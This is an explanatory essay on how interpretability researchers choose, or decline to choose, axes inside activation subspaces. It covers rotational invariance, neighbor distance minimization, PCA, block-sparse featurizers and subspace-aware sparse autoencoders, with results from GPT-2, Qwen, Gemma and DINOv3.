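# Choosing axes inside an activation subspace: whole-subspace reading, ICA, varimax and sparsity

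## Why a subspace comes without preferred axes

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. They look for parts of a network's internal state that carry one identifiable kind of information, such as the current word or the topic of a passage, and then test what the network does with that information. Often the part they find is a subspace, which is a plane or a flat region of somewhat higher dimension within the much larger space of states the network can be in. Many methods identify which subspace holds the information but fit the data equally well however the coordinate axes inside it are rotated. A researcher must therefore either use some further criterion to choose axes to name or describe the subspace only as a whole.

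The lack of preferred axes was a problem long before these networks existed. In the 1930s psychologists began to reduce large data sets to a few underlying factors and rotate the axes to make them easier to interpret. According to Rohe and Zeng, Charles Spearman and many others objected that the factors seemed to be rotationally invariant, meaning that every rotation of the axes fits the data equally well, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one. Factor rotation remained popular despite this objection.

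### Activations, directions and planes

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long list of numbers for each. The list at a given layer and position is an activation, and one can treat it as a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, it has 1,536 entries. The layers do not replace this vector. Each one reads it and adds something to it, so that, in the simplified form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives,

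$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)).$$

Here $r_\ell(t)$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and MLP is a step that processes each position separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream and usually credit this framing to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

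A direction in activation space is a vector $v$ of length 1. The dot product $\langle v, x\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far an activation $x$ extends along $v$. A subspace of dimension $b$ can be described by an orthonormal basis, which is a set of $b$ directions in the subspace, all at right angles to each other. These directions are the columns of a matrix $U$ with $d$ rows, where $d$ is the number of entries in $x$. The equation $U^\top U = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, states that the columns have unit length and are at right angles. The $b$ numbers $z = U^\top x$ are the coordinates of $x$ inside the subspace, and $UU^\top x$ is its projection, the point of the subspace nearest to $x$.

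Turning the axes means replacing $U$ by $UQ$, where $Q$ is a $b \times b$ matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$. In a plane such a matrix typically looks like

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix},$$

a turn by the angle $\theta$. The condition also admits reflections, which flip an axis, and "rotation" will cover those too. The points of the subspace stay where they are. Only their coordinates change, from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. A plane leaves one angle to choose, and a subspace of dimension $b$ leaves $b(b-1)/2$ of them.

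### Two ways to attach a meaning

Researchers can't read a vector's meaning directly from its numbers, so they look at the inputs that produce it. For a single direction, they usually list the top-activating examples. They run a large body of text through the network, compute $\langle v, x\rangle$ for every token, sort the results, and look for what the highest-scoring tokens have in common. If those tokens all refer to a programming language, they label the direction "programming language". Zhao, who uses this example, warns that the label is not evidence by itself. The direction should also activate only weakly in unrelated contexts, and editing the activation along it should change the network's behavior in the way one would expect from the label.

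The other tool starts from an activation instead of a direction. Suppose an activation encodes that the subject of the sentence is John, and nothing else. Then a sentence about John being on leave and a sentence about John's dog will produce nearly the same vector, while a sentence about Mary will not. Put the sentences with nearly equal vectors in one pile, and what they share is what the vector carries. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, made this precise. For a query activation $z^q$ and a function $f$ that takes an input to its activation, they define the $\epsilon$-preimage as

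$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z^q) \le \epsilon\},$$

the set of inputs whose activations lie within distance $\epsilon$ of the query. The researcher picks both the distance $D$ and the threshold. Since nobody can enumerate all possible sentences, Huang and colleagues trained a second network to propose members of the set and then checked each proposal against the original model. In a small transformer that they had trained to count letters, inputs with three and with four occurrences of a letter lay close together before one MLP layer. After it, only the inputs with the correct count remained in the preimage, so the layer had sharpened the count.

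Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, extended preimages from whole activations to subspaces. They collected about a million activations, projected them into a subspace, and searched for those whose projections pointed in nearly the same direction as the query's. In most cases they used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.

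Each list of top-activating examples is for one direction, so rotating the axes produces new lists and may change the labels. Preimages stay the same because they depend only on distances or angles between points, which rotation preserves. Someone can therefore label a subspace through its preimages without choosing axes.

### How neighbor distance minimization finds subspaces

Huang and Hahn needed such labels for neighbor distance minimization (NDM). This method is an unusually clear example of the missing axes, because we can write its objective in a few lines and see exactly what it leaves undetermined.

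NDM is based on the hypothesis that a network stores each group of mutually exclusive features in its own subspace, orthogonal to those of the other groups. The possible identities of the previous token form one such group, because if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token. Huang and Hahn argue that mutually exclusive features can share a few dimensions because they never occur together and so cannot interfere with each other. Features that often occur together need orthogonal directions.

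Their three-dimensional example shows how one might find these subspaces without knowing the features. Three mutually exclusive features are arrows in the horizontal plane, a second group of two features lies along the vertical axis, and each activation combines one feature from each group. Projecting the data onto the horizontal plane puts all the points on three lines, so each point has a close neighbor. Projecting the data onto a plane that contains the vertical axis and one horizontal direction scatters the points over the whole plane, with larger gaps between them. Small distances between neighbors are therefore a sign that the space has been divided well.

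The procedure runs as follows.

1. Take $N$ activations $h_1, \dots, h_N$ and an orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix $R$, which starts as the identity. Compute $\hat h_n = R h_n$ for each.
2. Cut every $\hat h_n$ into $S$ blocks of consecutive coordinates, $\hat h_n^{(1)}, \dots, \hat h_n^{(S)}$, at first small and of equal size.
3. Within each block $s$, find for each activation $n$ the other activation $n^*$ that lies nearest to it. The neighbor may differ from block to block.
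4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent, keeping $R^\top R = I$, so as to lower

$$L(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)}, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big).$$

5. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two blocks, that is, how much knowing one tells about the other, and divide it by the sum of their dimensions. Where the result exceeds a threshold, merge the two blocks, and from then on search for neighbors in the joint block. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

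Huang and Hahn also interpret NDM heuristically in terms of information. Statisticians can estimate entropy from nearest-neighbor distances, so shrinking those distances lowers the entropy $H(X_s)$ of each block. An orthogonal matrix does not change the entropy of the whole space, so the total correlation, $\sum_s H(X_s) - H(X_1, \dots, X_S)$, which measures how strongly the blocks depend on one another, must fall. The correspondence is loose because the entropy estimate averages the logarithms of the distances, while NDM averages the distances themselves. Including the logarithm did not help in preliminary experiments.

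NDM recovers known answers in small cases. Huang and Hahn trained a toy network to compress two exclusive groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions. NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional blocks, one for each group. In language models, its blocks often match recognizable variables such as the current token or the position in the text.

### What the objective leaves free

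Now pick any rotations $Q_1, \dots, Q_S$, one for each block and of matching size, and let $B = \mathrm{diag}(Q_1, \dots, Q_S)$ be the matrix with these along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Replace $R$ by $BR$. The new matrix is still orthogonal, since

$$(BR)^\top BR = R^\top B^\top B R = R^\top R = I,$$

so it is a legitimate candidate. Block $s$ of each activation changes from $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ to $Q_s \hat h_n^{(s)}$. Write $\delta = \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_m^{(s)}$ for the difference between any two activations in that block. After the change their squared distance is

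$$\|Q_s\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top Q_s^\top Q_s\,\delta = \delta^\top\delta = \|\delta\|^2.$$

Rotating the axes within each block leaves every distance inside that block unchanged. Each activation therefore keeps its nearest neighbor, each term of the sum keeps its value, and $L(BR) = L(R)$. The same holds if closeness is measured by cosine similarity, because rotation also preserves dot products. The mutual information between two blocks does not depend on the axes within each block, so the merging step cannot determine those axes either.

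NDM thus determines, at best, a list of subspaces. Within each block, any rotation of the rows of $R$ is as valid as the original rows. In their language-model experiments, Huang and Hahn started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and a 32-dimensional block has 496 free rotation angles. One of the blocks they found in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 256 dimensions and 32,640 free angles.

The axes in a finished $R$ depend on how it was trained. Training starts from the identity matrix, which represents the network's own coordinates, so these partly determine the final axes. Merging does not choose the axes, since it leaves the entries of $R$ alone or only reorders its rows. In the toy experiment, the axes of a six-dimensional block are those of three former planes placed side by side, then changed by further training whose loss did not depend on their orientation. Chance also affected the axes in the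 toy runs, because Huang and Hahn repeatedly multiplied the rows of two blocks by a random orthogonal matrix to escape poor solutions, then continued training. An axis may happen to line up with something meaningful, but nothing in the loss makes that likely.

The argument is not peculiar to neighbor distances. For any orthonormal basis $U$ of any subspace, and any rotation $Q$,

$$(UQ)(UQ)^\top = U\,QQ^\top U^\top = UU^\top.$$

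The projector $UU^\top$ maps each activation to its projection in the subspace. A method that scores a subspace by how well these projections reconstruct the data gives $U$ and $UQ$ the same score. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they summarize the firing of many neurons with a few shared signals, called factors. Zimnik, An and colleagues note in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* that rotated factors explain the recordings equally well if the map from factors to neurons is rotated the opposite way. The two rotations cancel because $(ZQ)(Q^\top V) = ZV$, where $Z$ holds the factors over time and $V$ maps them to neurons (Musacchio, 2026, *Sparse component analysis*).

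Some designers deliberately leave the choice of axes open. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, trained dictionaries that describe an activation as a sum of contributions from a few small subspaces, or blocks. They reason that a penalty on a block should depend only on the length of its coordinate vector, because any rotated basis of the block can express the same contribution. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested a version that keeps only the few blocks with the longest coordinate vectors for each input, but may use all the coordinates within those blocks.

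Rotations are only some of the basis changes that preserve a subspace. Replacing $U$ by $UA$ preserves it for any invertible matrix $A$, including one that stretches or shears. Reconstruction can still be exact if the decoding step undoes $A$, since $(UA)(A^{-1}U^\top) = UU^\top$. But stretching or shearing changes distances between coordinate vectors. For example, among the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the origin's nearest neighbor is $(1,0)$. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of three moves that point to $(3,0)$, so the nearest neighbor becomes $(0,2)$. Such a map would change both the NDM loss and the preimages. The constraint $R^\top R = I$ prevents gradient descent from bringing every distance down to nearly zero by shrinking the data.

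Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every operation that reads from or writes to the residual stream does so through an arbitrary full-rank linear map. One could therefore transform the whole stream by any invertible matrix, compensate in the other weights, and get an identical function. On this argument, the function that the network computes does not single out any axes or any measure of distance, including ordinary distance. Normalization layers narrow this freedom because they rescale a vector by its overall size. A simplified version that Elhage and colleagues tested gives the same result in any orthonormal basis, but a stretch would generally change the result. Trained transformers still favor some coordinates, and the paper tries to explain why. NDM and the block-sparse methods assume ordinary distance and leave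 the choice of rotation open.

### Two planes on which PCA fails

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an obvious way to choose axes. Its first axis is the direction along which the data vary most, its second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Because the learned coordinates of a block are arbitrary up to rotation, Fel and colleagues fit PCA to each block's contributions and display the block in the resulting axes. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) does the same for networks that control robots. PCA works well enough as a plotting convention, provided the variances differ. For data with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$, the variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top C v$. If $C = \sigma^2 I$, this equals $\sigma^2$ for every $v$, so PCA cannot rank the directions.

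Two small examples have exactly this property, and they will serve throughout. In the cross plane the two coordinates are independent of each other, and each is 0 with probability 0.9, $+1$ with probability 0.05 and $-1$ with probability 0.05. With probability 0.81 the activation sits at the origin. With probability 0.18 exactly one coordinate is active, and the point lies on an axis. Only with probability 0.01 are both active, which puts the point at a corner of a square. A scatter plot would look like the four tips of a plus sign around a heavy center, with four faint dots at the corners. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$, and independence makes their covariance zero. Along the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ the variance is

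$$0.1\cos^2\theta + 0.1\sin^2\theta = 0.1,$$

whatever the angle.

In the ring plane the seven weekdays, equally frequent, lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with day $k$ at the angle $\varphi_k = 2\pi k/7$ for $k = 0, \dots, 6$. The example is an idealized form of a known case: Jerpelea and Ananthram cite days of the week arranged on a circle as a feature that does not fit on a single direction. The mean is again zero, and the variance along the direction at angle $\theta$ is the average over the seven days of

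$$\cos^2(\varphi_k - \theta) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2\varphi_k - 2\theta).$$

Doubling the seven angles only reorders them around the circle, and the cosines of seven evenly spaced angles sum to zero. The second term therefore averages to zero, and the variance is $\tfrac12$ in every direction.

On both planes, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA has no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another. It still returns a pair when run on a finite sample, because sampling noise makes the variance slightly larger in some direction than in the others. A new sample will generally give a different pair.

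The planes still differ from each other. In the cross plane, one pair of axes makes each coordinate respond to different inputs. If those axes are turned by 45 degrees, an input that registered on one coordinate registers on both. The ring plane has no such pair, and the days that rank highest on an axis change as the axis turns. But its preimages are simple whichever axes are used. Neighboring days lie about 51 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.62, which is below Huang and Hahn's threshold of 0.85, so the preimage of a Monday activation contains only Mondays.

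The variances and covariances of the two planes differ only in scale, so they do not capture how the planes otherwise differ. A criterion that captures this must use finer properties of the data, such as kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are), or information from outside the data.

A researcher then has four options. The most cautious is to interpret the subspace as a whole, through its preimages or the shape of the data in it, and to use axes only as an aid to plotting. The second is independent component analysis (ICA), which selects the axes whose coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. The third is to seek sparsity, for example with the varimax rotation rule, by choosing axes on which each coordinate is large for a few inputs and near zero for the rest. The fourth is to set aside the statistics of the activations and use whichever axes the network's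 architecture, weights or training treat differently from the others.

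## The case for reading the subspace as one unit

An analyst can rotate the axes inside a subspace without changing the network, its activations or its outputs. Researchers who prefer to read the subspace as a whole conclude that any number that changes with the rotation at least partly describes the analyst's choice of axes. For example, if a point lies on the first axis of a plane, one unit from the origin, the absolute values of its coordinates add up to 1. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate is about 0.71 in size and the sum is about 1.41, although the point has not moved. Its distance from the origin is still 1, so on this view the distance can be a fact about the network, unlike the sum.

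### What survives a change of axes

John Wentworth's essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* extends the argument from rotations to any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Wentworth treats a network as a chain of functions, each mapping one layer's state to the next, and allows the coordinates to change at any layer as long as the neighboring functions undo the change. Polar coordinates would be as legitimate as the network's own. An interpretability tool should then give the same structure the same meaning in all of these coordinate systems.

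Very few properties pass this test. Near any one point, a layer function behaves like a matrix, and choosing new coordinates for its inputs and outputs can turn that matrix into any other of the same size and rank, so only the rank survives. For example, a layer may map 512 numbers to 512 numbers through a summary of 22, and no change of coordinates can hide this. Over larger regions, topology also survives, such as whether the inputs that share one output form a line, a circle or a knot. Wentworth guessed that the low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability, and topology for a small amount more. Sparsity was one example of what would be missing, because if any change of coordinates is allowed, some choice makes every layer function sparse, and finding sparsity is then uninformative. Wentworth concluded that one has to restrict the allowed changes.

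NDM and block-sparse featurizers allow only changes of coordinates that are rotations, which preserve much more, including the preimages and the shape of the cloud of points. The contribution of block $g$ to an activation is $U_g z_g$, where the columns of $U_g$ are an orthonormal basis of the block and $z_g$ holds the coordinates. Rotations can take $z_g$ to any vector of the same length and to no others, so Fel and colleagues make their penalty depend only on $\|z_g\|$. They conclude that the unit of description is the subspace.

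They reach the same kind of penalty from a probabilistic model. Suppose that each block is active with probability $\pi$, that the coordinates of an active block are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius $R$, and that Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ blurs the sum. The most probable code then minimizes

$$\tfrac12\Big\|x - \sum_g U_g z_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\frac{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)}{\pi},$$

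where $\mathrm{vol}(B_R)$ is the volume of the ball. An active block pays one fixed price wherever its coordinates fall. But a ball looks the same from every side, so the model assumes from the outset that no axis inside a block is special. It shows which penalty suits such features and leaves open whether a network has them.

The argument is strong against axes that a method leaves in an arbitrary orientation, but weaker against axes that a rule selects from the data. A rule that selects the axes on which the data are sparsest returns the same directions in activation space even if someone rotates the coordinates first. On the cross plane, it finds the two lines of the cross. The case for reading a subspace whole is strongest for data like the ring, where turning the circle by one day maps the seven points onto themselves, so every such rule ends in a tie between at least seven orientations.

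### Reading GPT-2 Small by subspaces

Huang and Hahn took this kind of reading furthest in language models. They ran NDM on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose residual stream has 768 entries. After the fifth layer, the method divided the stream into eleven subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions, and they labeled each using preimages, usually at a cosine threshold of 0.85.

One query was the word "a" in a passage about software licenses, where it followed the word "under". The preimage consisted of other occurrences of "a" in one subspace, words that came after "under" in a second, words at about the 118th position in their texts in a third, and words from passages about licenses and permission in a fourth. With other words as queries, the same four subspaces again yielded the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic, so all four could be labeled without choosing an axis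 inside them. Raising the threshold to 0.99 in the position subspace narrowed the matches to almost identical positions.

Preimages show what information is present, but the network might not use it. To test for use, Huang and Hahn replaced one subspace's share of an activation $h$ with the share from a different input, whose activation is $h'$. With $P = UU^\top$ the projector onto the subspace, the patched activation is

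$$\bar h = h + P(h' - h).$$

Since only $P$ appears, the result is the same for all axes inside the subspace.

Four of their five tests rely on a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 in detail. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Huang and Hahn took activations from altered versions, for instance with the two names at the start in reverse order, and patched one subspace at a time. The fifth test uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. If a subspace holds the whole of the relevant variable, patching it should change the output a great deal and patching the others should change little. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

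$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\Delta_i - \Delta_j|}{2S\sum_i \Delta_i},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the effect of patching subspace $i$ and $S$ is the number of subspaces. It is 0 when all effects are equal and close to 1 when a single subspace has all of it.

NDM averaged 0.71 over the five tests, each scored on the raw effect, the effect per dimension and the effect per unit of variance. Random axes cut into blocks of the same sizes averaged 0.21, as did the network's own coordinates, and two versions of PCA averaged 0.38 and 0.32. The next-best method, at 0.56, used subspaces that Huang and Hahn built by clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that represents each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many. NDM did best on the previous token, where patching one 64-dimensional subspace changed the gap between the model's scores for the two names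 by 3.60 and the next-largest change was 0.03. It did worse on the subject's name, where its raw coefficient was 0.50; Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 24 training settings, selected on the same five tests. The lead over the SAE clusters does not depend on that selection, since 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56, the best score among the clusterings. The choice of text also mattered, and the winning settings reached only 0.61 with activations from another corpus.

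No comparably detailed circuits were available for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, so Huang and Hahn wrote prompts that contradict facts a model has learned. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and ends with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Qwen copied about 60% of the time. Replacing Planck with an invented name throughout means the model has no fact to recall. Replacing only the first mention removes the false claim about Planck, so the model has no answer to copy for him.

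When Huang and Hahn patched one 256-dimensional subspace of Qwen from prompts with nothing to recall, the model copied every time. Patching the same subspace from prompts with nothing to copy did not change the rate of recalled answers. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern, and Gemma had subspaces with similarly one-sided effects. In blocks cut along random axes, the network's own axes or PCA axes, the two effects tended to rise and fall together. Rotating the axes within the 256-dimensional subspace does not change the finding about it. Huang and Hahn caution that the circuit involved is unknown, and that a subspace could affect recall by carrying information that supports it, such as the person's identity or the fact that the name occurs twice.

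Looking more closely at GPT-2, Huang and Hahn also found subspaces that are hard to describe with a single label. One 64-dimensional subspace signals that the current word has occurred before, provided the word is fairly rare, and otherwise carries the word itself. They suspect that NDM failed to separate two variables there. Five of the eleven subspaces after the fifth layer all carry the last few tokens, with small differences in span and detail. Two of the 32-dimensional ones have no clear reading, nor do four of the thirteen after the tenth layer.

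In one of these unreadable subspaces, nearly all activations point in about the same direction and differ only in length, which cosine similarity ignores. A subspace with the same pattern, after the ninth layer, had the largest effect in the test of the subject's position, 2.31 against 0.78 for the next largest. The network clearly uses that subspace, but preimages defined by cosine similarity could not show what for. Preimages defined by distance would depend on length and still be independent of the axes, so this is a weakness of cosine similarity rather than of the general approach.

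Block size is a more basic limit. NDM started from blocks of 32 dimensions in GPT-2, 64 in Qwen and 72 in Gemma, and merging only makes them larger. A variable with few possible values, such as sentiment, may occupy a much smaller subspace, and it would then share its block with something else. The analyst also still influences the boundaries between blocks, even when reading each block whole removes the choice of axes, because the boundaries depend on the settings. After the fifth layer of GPT-2, the 24 settings produced 5 to 14 subspaces.

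### Dictionaries of small blocks

Block-sparse featurizers use small subspaces, called blocks, of a few dimensions each. A dictionary can hold thousands of blocks, far more than could all be orthogonal to one another. For each activation, the featurizer has to determine which blocks are active and where in each active block the contribution lies.

In their Grassmannian version the columns of each $U_g$ are orthonormal. The featurizer computes $z_g = \gamma\, U_g^\top x$ for every block, with one learned scale $\gamma$, keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$, and sets the rest to zero. The vanilla version learns separate matrices for encoding and decoding. The group lasso version replaces the fixed count with shrinkage,

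$$z_g \mapsto \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|z_g\|},\, 0\Big)\, z_g,$$

which deletes short codes and shortens long ones without changing their direction. In all three, selection depends on a block's length alone. Many SAEs instead set negative coordinates to zero one at a time, which inside a block would confine the code to one corner of the subspace.

Fel and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known answers. They placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, and made each data point by adding four features. They then matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, and computed the fraction of the feature's variance that the block reconstructed. The three featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97, an SAE scored 0.53, and a calculation given the true subspaces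 scored 0.99. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a similar data set, on which the Grassmannian version scored 0.77, an SAE scored 0.36, and an SAE with its directions grouped by firing pattern scored 0.65. The Grassmannian version's lower score here may partly reflect tuning, since Fel and colleagues reported the best configuration of a sweep. Both data sets were made by adding features together, as the featurizer assumes, so the scores show only that the method can find blocks in data that contains them.

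Real activations come with no answer key, and reconstruction error is a poor judge because it falls whenever one enlarges the blocks. Fel and colleagues therefore counted bits. On the principle of minimum description length, the better dictionary is the one that transmits an activation, to a fixed accuracy, in the shorter message. The message has four parts:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \tfrac1N L_{\text{dictionary}}.$$

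They measure the information needed to specify which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, the coordinates inside those blocks, the remainder the blocks don't explain, and the dictionary, whose contribution is divided over $N$ activations.

Blocks reduce the first part most. With 4,096 blocks of three dimensions each and 16 of them active, naming the active blocks takes about 148 bits, compared with about 449 bits for naming 48 active directions among 12,288. The dictionary term also reflects the argument about rotations, because it counts $b(d-b)$ free numbers for a $b$-dimensional block in $d$ dimensions. That is exactly how many are needed to specify the subspace without specifying the orientation of its axes.

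On DINOv3, a vision model, the Grassmannian featurizer needed fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest messages. The advantage is less clear for the vanilla version because its best block dimension ranged from one to three depending on the setting, and a dictionary of one-dimensional blocks is an SAE. The minima were shallow, so Fel and colleagues rely on the direction of the effect rather than on any particular optimum.

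Fel and colleagues also measured how many of its dimensions a block uses, by computing the stable rank of its codes. This is the sum of the codes' squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. It equals 1 if the codes all lie on one line and $b$ if they spread evenly over $b$ dimensions. On DINOv3 the average settled between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions, and they infer that the model's visual concepts are roughly three-dimensional.

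That figure depends on the measure. Effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight, was about 60% of the available dimensions, or nearly ten, for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions at $b = 16$. Neither measure distinguishes one rich feature from several simple ones. For example, the ring plane and the cross plane each have equal variance in all directions and therefore a stable rank of 2, but the ring holds one circular variable and the cross holds two independent ones.

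### A curve detector without axes

Earlier researchers found curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image-classification network, and each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations. SAE directions trained on the same layer fill most of the gaps between those ranges, but each direction also covers only a narrow range. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that stays active at every orientation.

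They then showed the network synthetic curves, rotated step by step through a full turn, and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ at each orientation $\theta$. Because $\theta$ returns to its starting point, $m(\theta)$ traces a closed path, which one can write as a Fourier series with vectors for coefficients:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(a_\omega \cos\omega\theta + b_\omega \sin\omega\theta\big).$$

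For each whole number $\omega$, the vectors $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ span a plane inside the block, and the path's projection onto that plane completes $\omega$ loops in one full turn of the stimulus. The plane for $\omega = 1$ carries 59% of the variance and distinguishes all orientations. The plane for $\omega = 2$ carries 18% and does not distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees. The plane for $\omega = 3$ carries 12%, and the projection onto it repeats every 120 degrees.

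Here a variable from outside the network does what PCA could not do on the ring plane, and divides the block in a principled way. It still leaves the axes within each plane undetermined, because nothing but convention fixes which orientation counts as zero. Move the zero by an angle $\varphi$, and the coefficients become

$$a'_\omega = a_\omega\cos\omega\varphi + b_\omega\sin\omega\varphi, \qquad b'_\omega = b_\omega\cos\omega\varphi - a_\omega\sin\omega\varphi.$$

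The new pair spans the same plane, and $\|a'_\omega\|^2 + \|b'_\omega\|^2$ equals $\|a_\omega\|^2 + \|b_\omega\|^2$, so the plane's share of the variance is unchanged. If the path is a circle, the change only rotates the axes. We can say that the block represents orientation and which planes it uses, but no axis in those planes means "horizontal" until someone chooses which orientation counts as zero.

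A Fourier series can fit any closed path, so the higher terms might have been noise. Fel and colleagues tested this by keeping the first term of the block's input, replacing the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passing the result through the same block. The terms for $\omega = 2$ and $\omega = 3$ then held 0.04% of the variance each. In the network's raw response to the curves, these terms hold 26% and 17% of the variance, more than they do in the block, so the block captures the structure but understates it.

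In their view, the many narrow SAE directions are an artifact of a method that can assign only single directions. That seems fair for the SAE, whose directions depend partly on its designers' assumptions. But the argument doesn't apply to the neurons, which are part of the network and each respond to a narrow range of orientations, whatever basis an analyst prefers.

### Describing the inside of a block

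A block's length indicates how strongly its feature is present, and sometimes that is all one wants to know. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a simulated moving sun and found a DINOv3 block whose length followed the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun. Usually one also wants to know what varies inside the block. This raises the first serious objection to reading the block as one unit, because drawing, coloring or listing that variation requires coordinates. The known stimulus that helped with curves is rarely available, so Fel and colleagues fall back on PCA, despite its weakness where variances are equal. They color each image patch by using its first three principal coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue.

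The best reply is that rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the distances between codes. All the colors would change, but patches with nearby codes would still receive similar colors. The labels apply to regions of the block, such as the part that responds to the nose in a block for animal faces, and rotating the axes doesn't move those regions.

Fel and colleagues come close to reading a block as one unit when they steer SDXL, an image generator. They fitted a flexible grid to the curved cloud of a block's activations, set the block to one grid point at a time and generated an image from each. Neighboring points gave similar images, though the grid's two directions had no meaning in themselves. This approach can describe places in a block, but it does not help someone name a factor, such as size or color, that varies in the same way throughout the block, because naming a factor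 means picking out a direction.

### Subspace groups in language models

Fel and colleagues worked on vision and image-generation models and suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a closely related design, SASA, on language models. An encoder turns each activation $h$ into $K$ groups of $r$ numbers, $E_k h$. A gate keeps the $s$ groups with the greatest length, and the decoder $D_k$ maps each surviving group back into activation space. Training minimizes

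$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|h_i - \hat h_i\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^K \|D_k E_k\|_*,$$

where $\hat h_i$ is the reconstruction of $h_i$ and $\|\cdot\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Rotating the coordinates inside a group replaces $E_k$ by $Q^\top E_k$ and $D_k$ by $D_k Q$. The product $D_k E_k$, the reconstruction and the gate's ranking all stay the same, so this objective too is blind to the axes. The penalty pushes small singular values toward zero, which lets a group use fewer than $r$ dimensions.

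Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the design can work in an idealized case. They take a single feature, spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, and allow one active group per input. If the groups are wide enough and the penalty is small enough, every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to the same group, whose reconstruction map spans the feature's subspace. A sphere has no preferred axes, so one should obviously read this feature whole. The theorem does not cover several features that occur together.

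Their main experiment used GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six dimensions, with 20 groups active on each token. They compared this setup with three kinds of SAE with the same total number of directions and up to 120 active at a time. One of their measures is absorption, which occurs when the units that normally signal a feature stay weak on some inputs and other units represent it instead. For example, an SAE direction for weekdays might stay inactive on "Tuesday" because "Tuesday" has its own direction.

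| Measure on GPT-2 Small | SASA | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Language-modeling quality after reconstruction (higher is better) | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters of words (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% (best) |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% (best) |
| Identifying the member of a family (higher is better) | 86.2% | 68.9% (best) |
| Predicting activity from a verbal label (higher is better) | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

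On the first-letter benchmark, Dalili and Mahdavi scored the separate coordinates inside each group, which a rotation would change. For concept families such as weekdays, countries and colors, they scored each group's whole contribution, which does not depend on its axes. The family results are therefore the better evidence here, and they show a wide gap.

The member test may be biased against the SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi selected one group, or up to six SAE directions, by how well each detected the family as a whole, and then trained a classifier to tell the members apart. A direction that responds only to "Monday" is a poor detector of weekdays in general, so the selection may have left out the directions that would have helped the SAE.

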